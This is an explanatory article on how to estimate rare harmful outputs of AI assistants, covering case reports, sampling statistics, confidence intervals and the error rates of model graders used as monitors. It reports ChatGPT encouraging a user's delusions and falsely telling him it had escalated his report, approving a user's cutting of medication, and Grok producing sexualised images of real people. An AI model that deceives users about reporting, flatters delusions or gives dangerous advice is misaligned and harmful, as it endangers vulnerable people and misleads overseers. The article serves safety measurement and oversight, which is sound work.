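# Detecting rare harmful AI outputs that only one user sees

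## Why harm to one user at a time is hard to count

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that writes answers to what people type. A harmful output is an answer that breaks a stated standard of safe behaviour, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The assistant writes a new answer for one person each time, so usually only that person sees a harmful output, and they may not notice anything wrong. Estimating how often harmful outputs occur is partly a problem in survey statistics, and it resembles how drug regulators look for side effects after a medicine has gone on sale.

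One harmful answer seems to have come to light only because a man fell ill. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by doctors at the hospital that treated him, describes a 60-year-old with no psychiatric history who arrived at the emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was hallucinating within a day of admission and stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. The doctors traced his illness to sodium bromide, which he had bought online and used instead of table salt for three months. He wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and told them he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it.

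The doctors never saw their patient's conversation with ChatGPT, and what it told him remained unknown. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. This hints at what their patient might have read, but it isn't the answer he got, since "individual responses are unique and build from previous inputs". His answer may have included a sentence about cleaning products. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use that tell people not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

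Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. At the turn of 2026, users asked it to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results openly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, using data from a company that collects posts. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew its own random sample and estimated that 65% contained sexualised images of men, women or children. Women found altered pictures of themselves and demanded their removal, several governments opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. The restrictions did not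 extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, and neither estimate includes those images.

### Epistemic fragmentation

A term for this loss of a common view, "epistemic fragmentation", predates ChatGPT. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) is about targeted advertising, in which a platform uses data about each person to choose which adverts they see. The paper uses "personal context" to mean the facts about a person plus the content that person sees. Epistemic fragmentation is the condition in which each person's context is hidden from everyone else.

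Their argument starts with advertising regulators, who find bad adverts mostly by waiting for complaints. The people who complain are seldom the people at risk. A financial adviser can recognise a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher can notice an advert that preys on a teenager's worries about their body, but only because they see adverts that might mislead somebody else. In an article for The Conversation, Milano recalls the 2015 London Underground posters that asked "Are you beach body ready?" Reportedly only 378 people complained, of the hundreds of thousands who had probably seen them, and the regulator still took the matter up. So few complaints were enough because everybody saw the same poster, and even one would have told an official where to look. If the message appeared instead on 10,000 private screens in 10,000 different wordings, each wording would need its own complainant.

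Milano and colleagues think two obvious remedies fall short. The first is teaching people to be warier, but this doesn't help someone who has no way of learning that other people see better job adverts. A sexist advert also won't draw many complaints if the platform shows it only to people who agree with it. The second remedy is for platforms or regulators to search for bad adverts, but the harm often depends on who sees them. A gambling advert, for example, does the most damage when shown to an addict. To find such cases, a regulator would need a representative sample of adverts sorted by audience, which raises privacy concerns. A central body would also be deciding what counts as harm on everyone else's behalf.

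Much of this also applies to AI assistants, and the four researchers expected their idea to extend to other systems that personalise what people see online. Users can't see the answers other people get. There is also no expert bystander to notice a problem, as when the man asked about chloride with no pharmacist present. And people rarely complain about answers they enjoy, which was part of the problem with the over-flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

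The pessimism about monitoring applies less well to AI assistants. An advertising platform has to infer what a viewer is like, whereas people tell an assistant their age, diagnosis and dose, and the developer often holds the full transcript. The developer therefore has much of the context that Milano and colleagues thought platforms would lack, though not all of it, because whether an answer hurts someone can depend on circumstances the user never typed. Outsiders find assistants harder to monitor than adverts, because the big platforms keep public repositories of the adverts they run, while a public repository of assistants' answers would expose private conversations.

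*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a chatbot's health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, whereas a doctor's bad advice leaves an entry in a chart and a misleading advert stays up for regulators to see. This seems right as a general rule, though a user's own copy can survive. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had excerpts from their patient's chats to work with. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, describes a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died of a seizure. The New York Times had quoted a reply in which ChatGPT approved of her cutting up pills without telling her doctor. The claim that this advice led to her death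 is so far the family's allegation, but at least some of the wording is public. In both cases, outsiders saw excerpts only after the psychosis or death had occurred. DeVerna and colleagues also note that when people run an open model on their own computers, only they can see the conversation, so even the developer has no record of it.

### Risk, output, harm and report

People arguing about AI safety often conflate four things: a risky conversation, a harmful output, harm to a person, and a report of harm. Each can occur with few or none of the others.

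A conversation is risky when its subject or the user's state of mind would make a bad answer dangerous. A risky conversation can pass without a harmful output, as when someone mentions suicide and the assistant directs them to a crisis line. A harmful output can also occur in a conversation that doesn't look risky. A question about what can replace chloride seems like chemistry homework, so a filter that searches for users in distress would miss it.

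Harm is an injury or loss that an output helped to cause. A bad answer doesn't always lead to harm. When the doctors asked ChatGPT the chloride question, the reply included bromide, but they presumably didn't consume any. Harm can also follow from an answer that broke no rule, as happened to their patient if the text he read was about cleaning.

A company learns of harm through a report only if someone decides to send one and it arrives. Allan Brooks tried to report ChatGPT after it had spent nearly a month encouraging his delusions of saving the world. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. When Brooks asked for the matter to go to OpenAI at once, ChatGPT assured him that it was escalating the conversation internally, which Adler considers false. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety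 tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the text contained evidence of harmful outputs whether or not his report reached OpenAI.

Developers' figures are easy to misread if risky conversations are confused with harmful outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a measure of risky conversations. For harmful outputs in ordinary use, OpenAI gave only a relative change. After an update to its GPT-5 model, replies that fell short of its standard in challenging mental-health conversations became 65% less frequent. OpenAI didn't state the starting rate, so there could still be many failures or very few. It also reported 92% compliance on more than 1,000 test conversations, but it chose those conversations to be difficult and warns that the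 error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying 0.07% by the 8% failure rate on that test therefore wouldn't show how many people received a bad answer.

### Denominators and confidence intervals

A rate depends on the total that the cases are divided by. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%. The user rates are higher because one message is enough to count a user, while that user's ordinary messages lower the message rate. The suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, aren't comparable in this way because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

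Heavy users also make harm harder to count. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, according to Dupré's account of the Times's reporting. She counts once in a rate per user, but as much as a hundred people who each send 15 messages a week in a rate per message.

An invented assistant makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose this example service has 100 million users who hold 1 billion conversations a week, and one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful output. That comes to 10,000 harmful outputs a week, which yield quite different rates:

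| Denominator | Weekly total | Rate of harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, assuming ten per conversation | 10 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Users, assuming nobody receives two | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Both rates are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would quote one in a million and its critics would quote one in 10,000. The number of people affected also depends on how the harmful outputs are spread among users. If each affected person receives 20, the outputs reach 500 people a week instead of 10,000. If every output goes to a different person, about one user in 190 receives one over a year.

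Real services are larger than this. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the research firm Sacra. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, repeats OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week consult ChatGPT about health and wellness. If OpenAI's October 2025 rate of 0.07% still held, about 840,000 of the 1.2 billion users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

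Nobody can read a billion conversations, so people estimate a rate from a sample and attach a margin to account for chance differences between samples. The margin is usually a 95% confidence interval. If people drew many samples and calculated this interval from each one, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Grok images make a handy example, because The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* includes the raw counts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, a share of 65.0%. For a sample of that size the standard formula is

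p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share and n the number of images sampled. It gives 64.3% to 65.6%. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period, that is between 2.97 and 3.03 million, an uncertainty of about 1% either way. The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Here the formula gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000, or about 20% either way. The sample is just as large, but only 101 cases turned up in it, and for something rare the number of cases found sets the precision.

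The interval accounts only for sampling error, which does not explain why the 41% that Conger and colleagues reported lies far outside it. They counted only women, and did so conservatively, whereas the Center also counted men and children, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear.

### Surveillance after approval

Medicine faced the problem of rare, scattered harm long before software did. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before its maker withdrew it there in 1961. In 1964, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects, and other countries built similar systems.

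Thalidomide's effect was not especially rare among women who took it early in pregnancy, and proper testing might have caught it. But even a good trial is too small to catch rare reactions. Suppose a reaction affects one patient in 10,000 and a trial gives the drug to 3,000 people. The chance that the trial contains no cases is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. If 5 million people then take the drug, about 500 will have the reaction.

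A developer who tests an assistant before release is less likely to find a harmful output. A sample of a thousand ordinary conversations with the example service would have a 99% chance of containing none. Choosing difficult test cases, as OpenAI does, turns up more failures, but the failure rate in those tests doesn't reflect the rate in everyday use.

Yellow Cards are spontaneous reports, so they exist only when somebody suspects the drug and writes in. Together, these reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have seen, which is why DeVerna and colleagues want an equivalent for AI health advice. But nobody knows how many cases went unreported. In active surveillance, investigators decide in advance which records to search, such as the insurance claims of everyone who took a certain drug, and count the bad outcomes themselves instead of waiting for reports. They therefore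 know the total number of people as well as the number of bad outcomes.

For an assistant, a spontaneous report might be a user's complaint to the developer or a doctor's article about bromide. Active surveillance might be the developer grading a random sample of conversations. Suppose people report 1% of the example service's harmful outputs, so the developer receives 100 reports a week. If that number rises to 200, the assistant may be failing twice as often, or a news story may have doubled the share of people who complain. The developer can't tell which from the count alone. A random audit could show which it was, provided it found enough cases when only one conversation in 100,000 contains one.

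## What a random sample of conversations can show

In a random audit, a developer selects conversations by chance, each with a known probability, and a grader decides which ones contain a harmful output. Real graders make mistakes, but it helps to assume at first that this one doesn't, because then the only error comes from which conversations happened to be selected.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true share of conversations that contain a harmful output, and n the number of conversations in the sample. Each conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

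1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the example service, p is one in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one case on average, but the chance of finding none is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37%. The developer would need to sample about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A developer who finds no harmful outputs in a random sample of n conversations wants to know how large the true rate p could still be. One answer is the value of p at which the chance of finding none would be 5%, which is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three".

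Surgeons faced this problem before software companies did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations that the risk might not be zero. The rule works for any series of more than about 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a smaller one.

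If a random sample of 100,000 conversations from the example service contains no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is three in 100,000. At a billion conversations a week, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful outputs a week, three times the true number.

The upper bound is not a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as one out of caution can backfire in further calculations. Suppose a developer audits a million English conversations and a thousand Welsh ones, and finds no harmful outputs in either. The upper bounds are three in a million for English and three in a thousand for Welsh. A developer who treated these as estimates would assign the whole safety team to Welsh, even though its bound is higher only because the audit covered fewer Welsh conversations. The paper recommends combining the data with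 other knowledge, such as the rate in similar languages, and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

### How many conversations an estimate needs

Measuring a rate takes far more data than finding a first case. When the rate p is small, the standard error of its estimate from n conversations is about √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, 1/√k, where k = np is the expected number of cases. The 95% margin is therefore about 1.96/√k of the rate. For a margin of ±20%, k has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At one case per 100,000 conversations, that takes about 9.6 million conversations.

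| Conversations sampled | Expected cases | Chance of finding none | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | too few cases |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | too few cases |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | too few cases |
| 1 million | 10 | under 0.01% | ±62% |
| 9.6 million | 96 | practically zero | ±20% |
| 38.4 million | 384 | practically zero | ±10% |

The required sample size barely depends on the size of the service. A developer with 10 billion conversations a week would need the same sample of 9.6 million for the same precision. Reading them at a minute each would take a person 160,000 hours, or nearly 90 years of full-time work, so in practice the grader has to be a model.

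The same arithmetic applies to whether an audit could tell if a jump in user reports from 100 to 200 a week reflects a rise in the true rate. If the true rate had doubled, weekly samples of a million conversations would contain about 10 cases before and 20 after, but chance alone produces gaps nearly that large fairly often. The developer would need about 2.4 million conversations from each week to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

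A random sample that works well for studying ordinary use can easily miss rare harm. OpenAI's *Signals README* describes a monthly sample of 100,000 ChatGPT messages, which the company uses to publish statistics on what people use the assistant for. If a topic makes up 10% of messages, a simple random sample of that size estimates its share to within about 0.2 percentage points. If one message in a million were harmful, as in the example service, a sample of the same size would contain no harmful messages about nine times out of ten.

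### Intervals for a handful of cases

The usual formula for a confidence interval worked well for the Grok images but is unreliable when an audit finds only a few cases. It assumes that the number of cases follows a symmetric bell curve, and it calculates the curve's width from the observed share. With one expected case, the distribution is lopsided because the count can't fall below zero but can reach three or four. When the audit finds nothing, the formula gives zero plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes this point about small tests of language models, where a model that answers every question correctly gets a score of 100% with no margin of error.

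If many auditors each drew 100,000 conversations from the example service and calculated 95% intervals this way, only about 63% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Most of the intervals that missed it would come from the 37% of auditors who found nothing and reported a rate of exactly zero.

A larger sample doesn't steadily make the interval more reliable either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the usual 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because a sample with exactly one case gives an interval that reaches up to about 2.958 cases, while the expected number of cases rises from 2.955 at 591 observations to 2.960 at 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one case, and at 592 observations all of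 their intervals miss the true rate.

Even 100,000 conversations are too few for the usual formula when a failure is rare, because they may contain only one case. The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper warns against the formula for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", which might suggest that a sample this large is enough.

Two better intervals are easy to calculate. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", works directly from the probabilities of each possible count. Its upper limit is the rate at which an audit would find this few cases or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which an audit would find this many or more only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but works out its width from each rate under consideration, where the usual formula relies on the observed share. A rate of two in 100,000 implies some spread even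 if the audit found nothing, so the interval never collapses to zero. With x cases, observed share s = x/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(s(1 − s) + z²/(4n)).

For the example service, the three methods imply these totals of harmful outputs per week:

| Audit result | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cases in 100,000 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 38,400 | 0 to 36,900 |
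| 1 case in 100,000 | −9,600 to 29,600 | 1,800 to 56,600 | 250 to 55,700 |
| 10 cases in 1 million | 3,800 to 16,200 | 5,400 to 18,400 | 4,800 to 18,400 |
| 96 cases in 9.6 million | 8,000 to 12,000 | 8,200 to 12,200 | 8,100 to 12,200 |

The upper limits for a clean sample are higher than the 30,000 from the rule of three because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the whole 5% at the upper end.

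Clopper-Pearson guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true rate, but the share is usually higher than that, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative". They prefer Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval, as do Bowyer and colleagues. But Brown and colleagues also found that Wilson intervals are less reliable when the true rate is very close to zero. When the expected number of cases in a sample is about 0.18, only 84% of Wilson intervals include the true rate. For the example service, that would be a sample of about 17,600 conversations. A safety audit that finds no cases, or only one, is in this range, so Clopper-Pearson's slightly wider intervals seem worth accepting there. By ten cases, the choice of method hardly matters.

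### Many conversations from a few people

These calculations treat each conversation as independent evidence. Conversations with the same person tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering, so a hundred of them contain less information than a hundred conversations with different people.

The effect can be large even in ordinary tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was roughly as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

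A quick way to estimate the loss comes from medical surveys, where the clusters are clinics. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the average number of conversations per user in the sample. The intraclass correlation, ICC, is zero if one user's conversations are no more alike than those of different users, and one if each user's conversations are all the same. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect. When the ICC is one, this equals the number of users in the sample.

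Suppose that one user in 2,000 of the example service is vulnerable, that only these users receive harmful outputs, and that 2% of their conversations contain one. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, and the ICC is about 0.02. Even with an ICC this low, a sample of 100 conversations from each of 1,000 users has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. Those 100,000 conversations estimate the rate only about as precisely as 34,000 conversations from different users would. The chance of finding no harmful output rises from 37% to 65%, mainly because most groups of 1,000 users would include no vulnerable user.

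Outside researchers often have samples like this because they depend on people who donate their histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, an average of about 460 each. If the pattern of harm in the example service held there, a sample of that size would contain 1.4 harmful outputs on average. Because the conversations come from only 300 people, the chance of seeing none would be about 86%, compared with 25% for the same number of unrelated conversations. Participants also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users.

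One remedy is to keep only one conversation per person. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier messages change an assistant's answers, did this with PRISM, a public collection of conversations. It started with 7,125 conversations and had 1,384 left after this step and its other exclusions. A developer who draws at random from a billion conversations needs this remedy less. A sample of 100,000 would include, on average, 0.01 conversations from someone who had 100 that week, so the same person would rarely appear twice.

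Keeping one conversation per person also changes what the audit measures. Suppose that 1% of the example service's users hold 100 conversations a week each, that these make up a tenth of all conversations, and that half of all harmful outputs occur in them. Sampling by conversation gives the right rate per conversation, 10 per million. An auditor who picks users at random and takes one conversation from each would get about 6 per million, because the heavy users make up only 1% of that sample. To recover the rate per conversation, the auditor has to weight each conversation by the number its user held.

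Sampling by message favors long conversations, since a conversation with 200 messages has 200 chances of being selected. For Signals, OpenAI switched to this method from picking conversations and then one message from each. The change altered some of the reported shares, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*.

These choices matter because heavy users differ from everyone else, as Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, using random conversations from each day and the complete histories of 11,905 users. People who used Copilot on more days wrote more complex messages and gave it more complex and professional tasks. They had done so from early on, and individual habits changed very little. An auditor therefore can't use casual users' conversations to predict what heavy users will see after they have used a product for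 a while. The study also found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations that many researchers use, greatly over-represents heavy, proficient users compared with Copilot.

### Use that the sample leaves out

Coverage is the share of all use that an audit can sample from. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not close gaps in coverage.

The pool of conversations available for sampling can have large gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers accounts that individuals manage, but not enterprise accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Up to December 2025, the data also excluded users who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. OpenAI built Signals to study how people use ChatGPT, not to search for harm, but a safety audit that used the same pool would miss conversations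 with teenagers who gave their age and conversations that users deleted out of embarrassment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of OpenAI's models, also left out temporary chats and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products on a model. Developers can't sample conversations with models that people run on their own computers.

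Researchers sometimes exclude the most dangerous subjects. *Beyond the Final Prompt* removed conversations about self-harm and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, to protect privacy and because judging them would require specialists. That is sensible for a study of context, but researchers can't use the sample to estimate how often an assistant gives lethal advice.

Suppose an audit of the example service can't reach 20% of conversations, and that 8,000 of the 10,000 weekly harmful outputs occur there:

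| Part of the service | Conversations a week | Harmful outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the audit's reach | 800 million | 2,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Excluded | 200 million | 8,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Whole service | 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

An auditor who sampled 40 million conversations from the first group would find about 100 cases. Applying that rate to the whole service gives an estimate of 2,500 harmful outputs a week, with a 95% margin of roughly 500 either way. The true figure is four times as high. Sampling 400 million conversations from the same group would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

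The excluded conversations in this example are 16 times as risky as the rest, but they would still account for more than half of the harm if they were only a little over four times as risky. It is hard to guess whether real excluded conversations are that risky. People may choose a temporary chat for things they would hesitate to tell a doctor, while business accounts may contain mostly spreadsheets and code.

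A small sample from the excluded group, perhaps from people who agree to it, could miss many harmful outputs. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean conversations would still be consistent with as many as 600,000 harmful outputs among the 200 million. To rule out a rate of one in 25,000, the auditor would need 75,000 clean conversations. Even then, the result would apply only to people willing to share their conversations.

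### Harm that builds up over many sessions

A conversation can cause harm without containing a single bad answer for an audit to find. OpenAI's safety tools flagged many of the messages that fed Allan Brooks's delusions, but in a gentler case, each reply could be merely warm and encouraging on its own. A grader who saw only one exchange would pass it, correctly by any standard written for single answers.

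Showing the grader some of the earlier conversation helps only a little. For Signals, OpenAI gave its classifiers up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, each cut off at 5,000 characters. That is enough to identify a topic, but it leaves out everything from the previous day.

A larger random sample of conversations wouldn't fix this. Suppose 10,000 users of the example service are slowly being harmed over a month, each holding 40 conversations, and a grader needs to see at least two of one person's conversations to notice. The service handles about 4 billion conversations that month. A random sample of 100,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including at least two conversations from the same harmed user.

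An auditor has to sample people and read their histories to see this kind of harm. With 10,000 cases among 100 million users, an estimate within 20% would again need 96 cases, so the auditor would have to read about 960,000 histories. At 40 conversations each, that is 38 million conversations. Reading a person's whole month also intrudes far more on their privacy than reading one exchange.

The Copilot histories that Hicke and Tomlinson assembled would suit such a study, though they were studying how people learn to use an assistant. Their finding that individual habits barely change is weak evidence against slow harm, because they tracked coarse features such as message length, subject and type of task, and averaged every result over more than 200 users. A person who talked about mathematics every day for a month, as Brooks did, could become delusional without changing subject.

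## Correcting for graders that make mistakes

The models that grade large audits misjudge some outputs. Three numbers measure a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. Precision also depends on how common harm is, so it can be very low even when sensitivity is high and the false-positive rate is low.

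*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, for a grader that runs on real traffic. After each of Claude's responses, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the model's working memory. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones.

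Self-assessment screens for people who misuse Claude, such as hackers and fraudsters. It is not a reliable check on Claude's own conduct, as 吕 (2026) notes in *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A dangerous answer to an innocent question, such as the one about chloride, could easily go undetected. But the figures give a rough idea of what a good, cheap grader can do.

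Suppose the example service had a grader for harmful outputs with the same 78% and 1%. In a week it would sort the billion conversations like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7,800 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 989,990,100 | 999,990,000 |
| Total | 10,007,700 | 989,992,300 | 1 billion |

The precision is 0.08%, or about one harmful output in every 1,283 flagged conversations. A person reading the flagged conversations at a minute each would take about 21 hours to find one harmful output. The grader is right about 99% of all conversations, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of them.

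If the grader produces a score, the developer can flag fewer conversations by raising the cutoff, but then the grader misses more harmful outputs. OpenAI describes this trade-off in its search for users in distress, where it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

### Subtracting the false alarms

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. Let p be the true rate, q the flagged share, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate. Flags come from harmful outputs that the grader catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong, so

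q = pS + (1 − p)F.

Subtracting F from both sides gives q − F = p(S − F), and therefore

p = (q − F)/(S − F).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Researchers who study models as graders have adopted it, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cites the original paper. For the example service, the flagged share is 1.00077%, so the correction gives (1.00077% − 1%)/(78% − 1%), or 0.001%, which is exactly one in 100,000.

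This only works because the example assumes that F is known exactly. Suppose the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%. The corrected estimate becomes 1.31 million harmful outputs a week, when the true number is 10,000. If the developer believes the rate is 1.1%, the estimate is minus 1.29 million. Rounding alone can shift the estimate by up to 650,000, because a rate reported as "1%" could be anything from 0.95% to 1.05% if the developer rounded it to one decimal place.

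A developer could measure the false-positive rate more precisely by running the grader on conversations that people have confirmed to be harmless. About 38,000 of them would be enough to measure the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate of harmful outputs could still be off by 1.3 million. To estimate harmful outputs to within 20%, the developer would need to know the number of false alarms, which is about 10 million, to within about 1,540. That would take about 16 billion confirmed harmless conversations, as many as the service handles in 16 weeks. With a perfect grader, the developer would need a sample of only 9.6 million conversations.

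Misjudging the grader's sensitivity distorts the estimate far less. If the developer thinks the grader catches 70% of harmful outputs when it actually catches 78%, the estimate rises from 10,000 to about 11,200.

The correction works well for common topics, even with the same mistake about the false-positive rate that made the estimate of harmful outputs useless. If a topic comes up in 10% of conversations, a grader with the same error rates would flag 8.7% of all conversations. A developer who assumed a false-positive rate of 0.9% would then estimate the topic's share at 10.1%.

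### Measuring what a grader misses

To measure sensitivity, a developer needs a set of known harmful conversations, which is hard to get when the harm is rare. Zhang and colleagues treated a stronger classifier's flags as correct, so their 78% measures agreement with another model. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment misses everything the classifier misses, then self-assessment's true sensitivity is 78% of 80%, or about 62%. Its true sensitivity could also be higher than 78%, if it catches most of what the classifier misses. The lower figure is more of a concern because two models from one company plausibly miss the same harms.

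Sensitivity can also change when the developer changes the model. In a comparison of four model sizes, self-assessment's sensitivity ranged from about 16% in the smallest to 96% in the largest at the same 1% false-positive rate, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). If the example service switched from the smallest model to the largest, its grader would catch 9,600 harmful outputs a week instead of 1,600. Confirmed cases would rise sixfold even though the assistant's behavior had not changed.

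Outsiders can test a detector with made-up cases. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported such a test of the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. If 12 accounts were independent trials, the result would rule out an alert rate above about 22%.

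OpenAI disputes the test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The company says alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the testers' organisation, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a prompt alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations led to a notification. If OpenAI is right, the 22% ceiling would be too pessimistic for established accounts. The system might also have detected a conversation but failed to alert the parent. Tests like this can't measure false positives, because every planted conversation is a real positive.

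### Reviewing both the flagged and the unflagged

A developer can avoid depending on assumed error rates by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions. In two-phase sampling, a cheap screen first sorts conversations into flagged and unflagged. Careful reviewers then grade a random sample from each group, and the developer scales up what they find:

estimated total = N₁ × (x₁/n₁) + N₂ × (x₂/n₂),

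where N is the number of conversations in a group, n the number reviewed and x the number of harmful outputs found. A poor screen makes the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it, because reviewers look for harm in both groups.

Suppose reviewers of the example service grade 50,000 conversations from each group. They would find about 39 harmful outputs among the flagged conversations. Each stands for about 200 conversations, so the estimate is 7,800 harmful outputs, with a 95% interval of roughly 5,500 to 10,700.

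A sample of 50,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.11 harmful outputs on average, so it would probably contain none. If reviewers find none, the rule of three still allows up to about 59,000 missed cases among the 990 million unflagged conversations. About one time in ten, they would find a case. Since each sampled conversation represents 19,800, that one case would raise the estimate from 7,800 to 27,600.

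A plain random sample of 100,000 would take the same amount of work. If it found one case, the true total could still be as low as 250, a much weaker lower limit than the two-phase design gives. If it found none, the upper limit would be 30,000, about half of what the two-phase design allows for missed cases alone. Two-phase sampling with an even split is therefore good for proving that a problem exists, but not that it is small.

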